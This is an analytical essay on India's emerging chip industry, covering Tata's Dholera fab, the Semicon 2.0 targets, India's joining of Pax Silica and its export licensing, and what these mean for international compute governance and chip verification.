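Tata Electronics, part of one of India's largest business groups, is building the country's first commercial chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat, using processes licensed from Taiwan's Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC). The factory's processes will be much too old to make competitive AI accelerators, so for the next several years India will matter to compute governance mainly through the rules it applies to chips made in other countries.

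### India's first chip factory

The Dholera plant will cost about $11 billion and is meant to produce 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to equip India's first commercial chip fab*. Most accounts, including the 2025 annual report of Tata's holding company, say it will start at 28 nanometers. But TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the plant will at first rely mainly on a 90-nanometer process. Tata replied that it had always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nanometers and add 28 later. PSMC said its partnership with Tata covers nothing more advanced than 28 nanometers.

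The schedule has also slipped. Tata had aimed for commercial production by the end of 2026, but Vaishnaw, the IT minister, now expects it in mid-2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 construction was at an advanced stage and Tata said it would meet its commitments.

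ASML and Tata signed a memorandum in May 2026 that covers lithography machines, training and help with the supply chain. At 28 nanometers, a plant like this would normally use immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water, and wouldn't need extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC makes its 7-nanometer chips with immersion machines too, so India could use some of the plant's equipment for a much more advanced process if it had engineers who could develop one.

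The first customers want more ordinary products. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, is preparing to make power-switching transistors at Dholera, and the Indian design company L&T Semiconductor is exploring whether it can have its chips made and packaged there.

India has approved 12 chip plants. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* lists the Dholera plant, a silicon carbide plant, a plant for gallium nitride displays and nine packaging plants. Five were in commercial production by late September, according to Hindustan Times' *Beyond the fabs* (2026). One of them, CG Semi's $870 million packaging plant, will handle 200 million chips a year at first, according to Stan's *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (2026).

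Packaging is the quickest way for India to start making AI hardware. NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, wants India to be among the top three packaging countries by 2035 and to master TSMC-style packaging of processors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Officials would then have to track accelerators in one more country, but India would still import the dies and the memory.

India's government hopes to add four or five more fabs under Semicon 2.0, according to *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). The India Semiconductor Mission, which runs the program, will pay 40% of the eligible cost of a silicon plant. An applicant must invest at least ₹20,000 crore (about $2 billion), plan for 40,000 wafers a month and own or license a process that is ready for production. Applicants will almost certainly have to license the process from a foreign company, whose government can attach conditions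 to the license.

### Official targets and a more cautious roadmap

Vaishnaw wants much more advanced factories soon. Indian Infrastructure's *Semicon 2.0 to target 7nm-3nm chip technologies* reports a goal of making 7 to 3 nanometer chips within eight years. Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0* gives target dates of 2032 for 3 nanometers and 2035 for 2 nanometers. TSMC took about 18 years to get from 90 nanometers to 3. If Dholera produces its first wafers in 2028, India would have four years to reach 3 nanometers by the 2032 target.

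NITI Aayog's roadmap instead advises India to stop trying to catch up in the foundry race. It favors older processes, packaging and design, with advanced processes only where the national interest calls for them. The minister's plan has India meeting 70–75% of its own chip demand by 2029, while the roadmap aims for 15–25% by 2030. The roadmap is far more believable, and the cabinet's own announcement lists advanced processes under research rather than factories.

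A country might be able to build advanced factories sooner by getting technology from an established company. The Japanese company Rapidus, founded in 2022, began making prototype 2-nanometer transistors in 2025 with technology from IBM and a machine from ASML. Japan had decades of chipmaking experience to draw on, and a prototype is a long way from mass production. Even so, help from a company like IBM would make India's 2032 target slightly less unlikely.

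### How far Dholera is from AI accelerators

In 2006, Nvidia used a 90-nanometer process to make a graphics chip with 681 million transistors, less than 1% of the H100's 80 billion, so making an AI accelerator on such a process would be pointless.

Making an AI chip becomes conceivable at 28 nanometers. Google used a 28-nanometer process for its first TPU, which it began using in 2015. The chip could run trained models but couldn't train new ones. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 92 × 8 = 736. That is about a twentieth of the H100's TPP and far below both the American and the Indian control thresholds.

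A whole factory of such chips would look surprisingly powerful on paper. A wafer has room for about 175 of them. If 70% work and Dholera makes nothing else, its yearly output would be

50,000 × 12 × 175 × 0.7 × 736 ≈ 54 billion TPP

or 3.4 million H100-equivalents, almost four times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But that would take more than 73 million chips, which could draw over 5 gigawatts. Each would read its memory at about a hundredth of the H100's speed, and large language models spend much of their time waiting for memory. Nobody could usefully connect so many weak chips for a frontier training run.

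A modern design team would improve on Google's 2015 chip, especially with faster memory. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging is therefore part of what keeps a large 28-nanometer factory from being a serious source of AI compute. India is trying to build up its packaging capacity.

### Do designers bring factories?

India's history suggests design hubs don't build their own factories, or at least not quickly. Texas Instruments opened its Bengaluru design center in 1985, so 43 years will have passed before India produces its first commercial wafer. Britain has had the chip designer Arm since 1990 and still has no advanced chip factory.

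Israel is the best example of a design hub that later gained chip factories. Intel opened a design center in Haifa in 1974 and a factory in Jerusalem in 1985, and it now makes advanced processors in Kiryat Gat. The early design team probably helped persuade Intel to build factories in Israel. But Intel owns the Kiryat Gat factory, so Israel didn't gain an independent source of chips.

A country's chip designers can also help it attract factories by being customers. Orders from Apple, Nvidia and AMD gave TSMC a reason to build in Arizona, although American subsidies and political pressure helped too. But Bengaluru's engineers work mostly for foreign companies, so they bring much less business to an Indian factory than one would expect from their number.

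Chip design has often grown out of manufacturing. Taiwan's largest chip designer, MediaTek, began in 1997 as a spin-off from the manufacturer UMC, and Samsung was making memory chips long before it designed phone processors.

Design skills also don't carry over to chip manufacturing. Tata has sent "a couple of hundred" people to PSMC in Taiwan for training, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training*. One person familiar with the program said, "Talent is the biggest gap." NITI Aayog also reports shortages of specialists in fabrication, packaging and testing.

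Malaysia started with packaging in the 1970s and is now moving into design. In 2025 it agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. Vietnam has far fewer designers than India, but Viettel, a telecom company owned by its defense ministry, broke ground on the country's first chip factory in January 2026, less than two years after Tata broke ground at Dholera in India. A country's first factory seems to depend more on state money and political will than on how many designers it has.

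### What India has agreed to

India and the United States launched the TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) initiative in February 2025, with semiconductors as a core area. That December, the United States brought a group of partners together around Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, but left India out. India joined on February 20, 2026, as tensions over tariffs and energy were easing, Roy (2026) reported in *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*. The two governments also signed a bilateral addendum on AI, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*.

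Bhandari (2026) notes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the Pax Silica declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once, and reads it as an effort to spread American AI technology to other countries before Chinese technology reaches them. The declaration promises trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology, so far without a licensing requirement. Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, India was a second-tier country and would have needed licenses for advanced chips.

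Pax Silica is a declaration, not a treaty, and Bhandari says its finer details are still missing. He expects India to keep hedging against crippling dependence on the United States. He thinks that if India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons and not at Washington's request, as it did with Huawei's telecom equipment. India has also signed chip partnerships with the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands and Germany, according to government slides published by the Press Information Bureau.

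For now, India needs American chips. Its public AI program has a shared pool of more than 45,000 GPUs, according to The Hitavada's *India approved 12 chip manufacturing projects* (2026), and Bhandari notes that the country's computing power comes from Nvidia and Google. Washington could therefore put a lot of pressure on India, but each time it did, India would have more reason to seek alternatives.

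Trade with Russia is the hardest test so far of whose rules India will follow. India never joined the Western sanctions, and in October 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia in five months. Such servers hold eight accelerators each, so the shipments may have contained almost 9,000. A year later India began requiring licenses for advanced chips, so its officials can now stop such a sale, but they will decide for themselves when to do so.

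Cooperation has been slow to benefit India's chip industry. Besides the slow licensing on both sides, Mittal describes a partnership under the American CHIPS Act that began in September 2024 with a study of the industry. The study appears to be finished, but neither government has announced what funding or programs will follow.

Malaysia has more reason to be disappointed. It has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, yet the November 2026 rule put it on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion. Smuggling through Malaysia may well justify the listing, but other governments could still conclude that adopting controls brings them little benefit.

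### The "second China" worry

According to Mittal, Indian industry representatives have told Americans that India won't become a "second China" that acquires foreign technology and then dominates the supply chain. In Outlook Business' *India To Be On Par With China On Chips By 2032*, Vaishnaw says India will compete with the leading chip countries by 2032 but doesn't want to undermine anyone's progress.

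These assurances can't bind a future government, and India's plans are more ambitious than they suggest. NITI Aayog wants India to concentrate on potential chokepoints and "create enduring global dependence" in areas such as packaging and materials. Taiwan and the Netherlands already hold similar positions, so the aim isn't sinister, but achieving it would give a later Indian government the means to bargain over other countries' rules.

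Mittal thinks India and the United States should agree on a legal framework instead of arguing about intentions. It would set out who owns jointly developed designs and let both governments see how companies use the technology. This is also the better approach for compute governance, which isn't harmed when an Indian competitor takes business from American companies, as long as that competitor accepts inspectors. Even a small, friendly producer could do a great deal of harm by refusing them.

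### Should chipmaking stay concentrated?

Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". If governments one day want to restrain AI development, tracking new chips from a few factories would be much easier than finding chips already sold. He recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, at a minimum allowing exports only to places likely to accept verification later. Today the United States and China could make an agreement and bring their allies along, but he worries that this would get harder if AI development spreads to countries that follow neither.

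India is such a country, and its nuclear history suggests how it might respond to inspectors. It never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. But in its nuclear deal with the United States, completed in 2008, it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international safeguards in return for access to foreign fuel and technology. It kept the other reactors and its weapons program outside the safeguards. India would quite possibly accept a similar bargain for AI, with inspectors in commercial data centers but not in military ones. That would leave a serious gap for Barnett's purposes, though other nuclear powers might insist on the same exemption.

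The main argument for spreading chip production is that factories concentrated in one place can fail together. NITI Aayog points to chip shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic and to India's reliance on imports for 90–95% of its supply. An earthquake or a war in Taiwan would do far more damage than the pandemic did.

These aims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose each country with advanced factories has a 2% chance per year of a disaster that stops production. If one country makes everything, the yearly chance of losing everything is 2%. With three countries and independent disasters, it is

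0.02³ = 0.0008%

Suppose also that each country has a 5% chance of eventually refusing inspectors. The chance that all cooperate is 0.95³ ≈ 86% with three countries, but 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% with ten. The numbers are invented, but the first two additional countries provide nearly all the protection against a total loss, while every later one adds to the risk of a refusal. TSMC's factories in Arizona and Japan spread production without adding another company for officials to deal with.

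Critics of exclusion also argue that it pushes countries to build alternatives, as India has done before. In the 1980s the United States declined to sell India the more powerful Cray supercomputer it had asked for. India set up a state computing center in 1988 and three years later presented its own supercomputer, which connected many ordinary processors from the British company Inmos. After American pressure led Russia to cancel a transfer of rocket engine technology in 1993, India needed about two decades to fly its own engine of that type successfully. It took India much longer to develop a component that was hard to manufacture than to build a system from parts it could buy.

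If India were cut off from TSMC, it would probably repeat this pattern. Its engineers could design accelerators within a few years but would have to find another foundry, and SMIC might have spare capacity in the 2030s. India's rivalry with China makes it unlikely to use SMIC, but Malaysia or Vietnam could do so more easily. Cutting countries off from TSMC could therefore send customers to China's foundry industry, the only one that the American government can't direct.

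Barnett's rule makes sense for extreme-ultraviolet machines and for equipment to make HBM, which few countries need and would add directly to the world's AI compute. Applying it to 28-nanometer plants would lose a lot of goodwill and add little security. The best time to ask for verification is when a country seeks a license for an advanced process, because it then has something to gain by agreeing.

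### Signs of a move toward independent compute

| Sign | India in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A locally owned company tapes out a data center accelerator | Still a goal; 23 tape-outs completed under the design program |
| A chipmaker licenses it a process at 16 nanometers or below | PSMC's partnership stops at 28 |
| Factories order extreme-ultraviolet machines or equipment for multi-pass printing | ASML memorandum for a 28–110 nanometer plant |
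| Companies start making HBM or packaging it with processors | No HBM production; the packaging is a goal for 2035 |
| The government licenses sales that its partners' controls would forbid, or refuses checks on buyers | Licensing of advanced chips since October 2025, with little public record so far |

Barnett warns that there may be no reliable indicators before governments lose the ability to restrain AI. That fear is reasonable for algorithms and smuggled chips, but too pessimistic for factories. The Indian cabinet approved the Dholera plant in February 2024, more than four years before its expected start, even though the plant will use processes that other companies mastered long ago. An advanced plant would probably take longer, and outsiders would see the construction site, the machines and the foreign engineers.

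A tape-out gives less warning than a new factory, since the foundry already exists. An Indian accelerator made by TSMC would be a commercial success and little cause for concern, because TSMC could still refuse the next order. It would be more worrying if SMIC made the company's next chip. The company would first need design software from outside the United States, because American suppliers need a license to support advanced designs for Chinese factories. An Indian designer that began replacing its Synopsys and Cadence tools with Chinese ones would therefore deserve attention well before India had an advanced factory.
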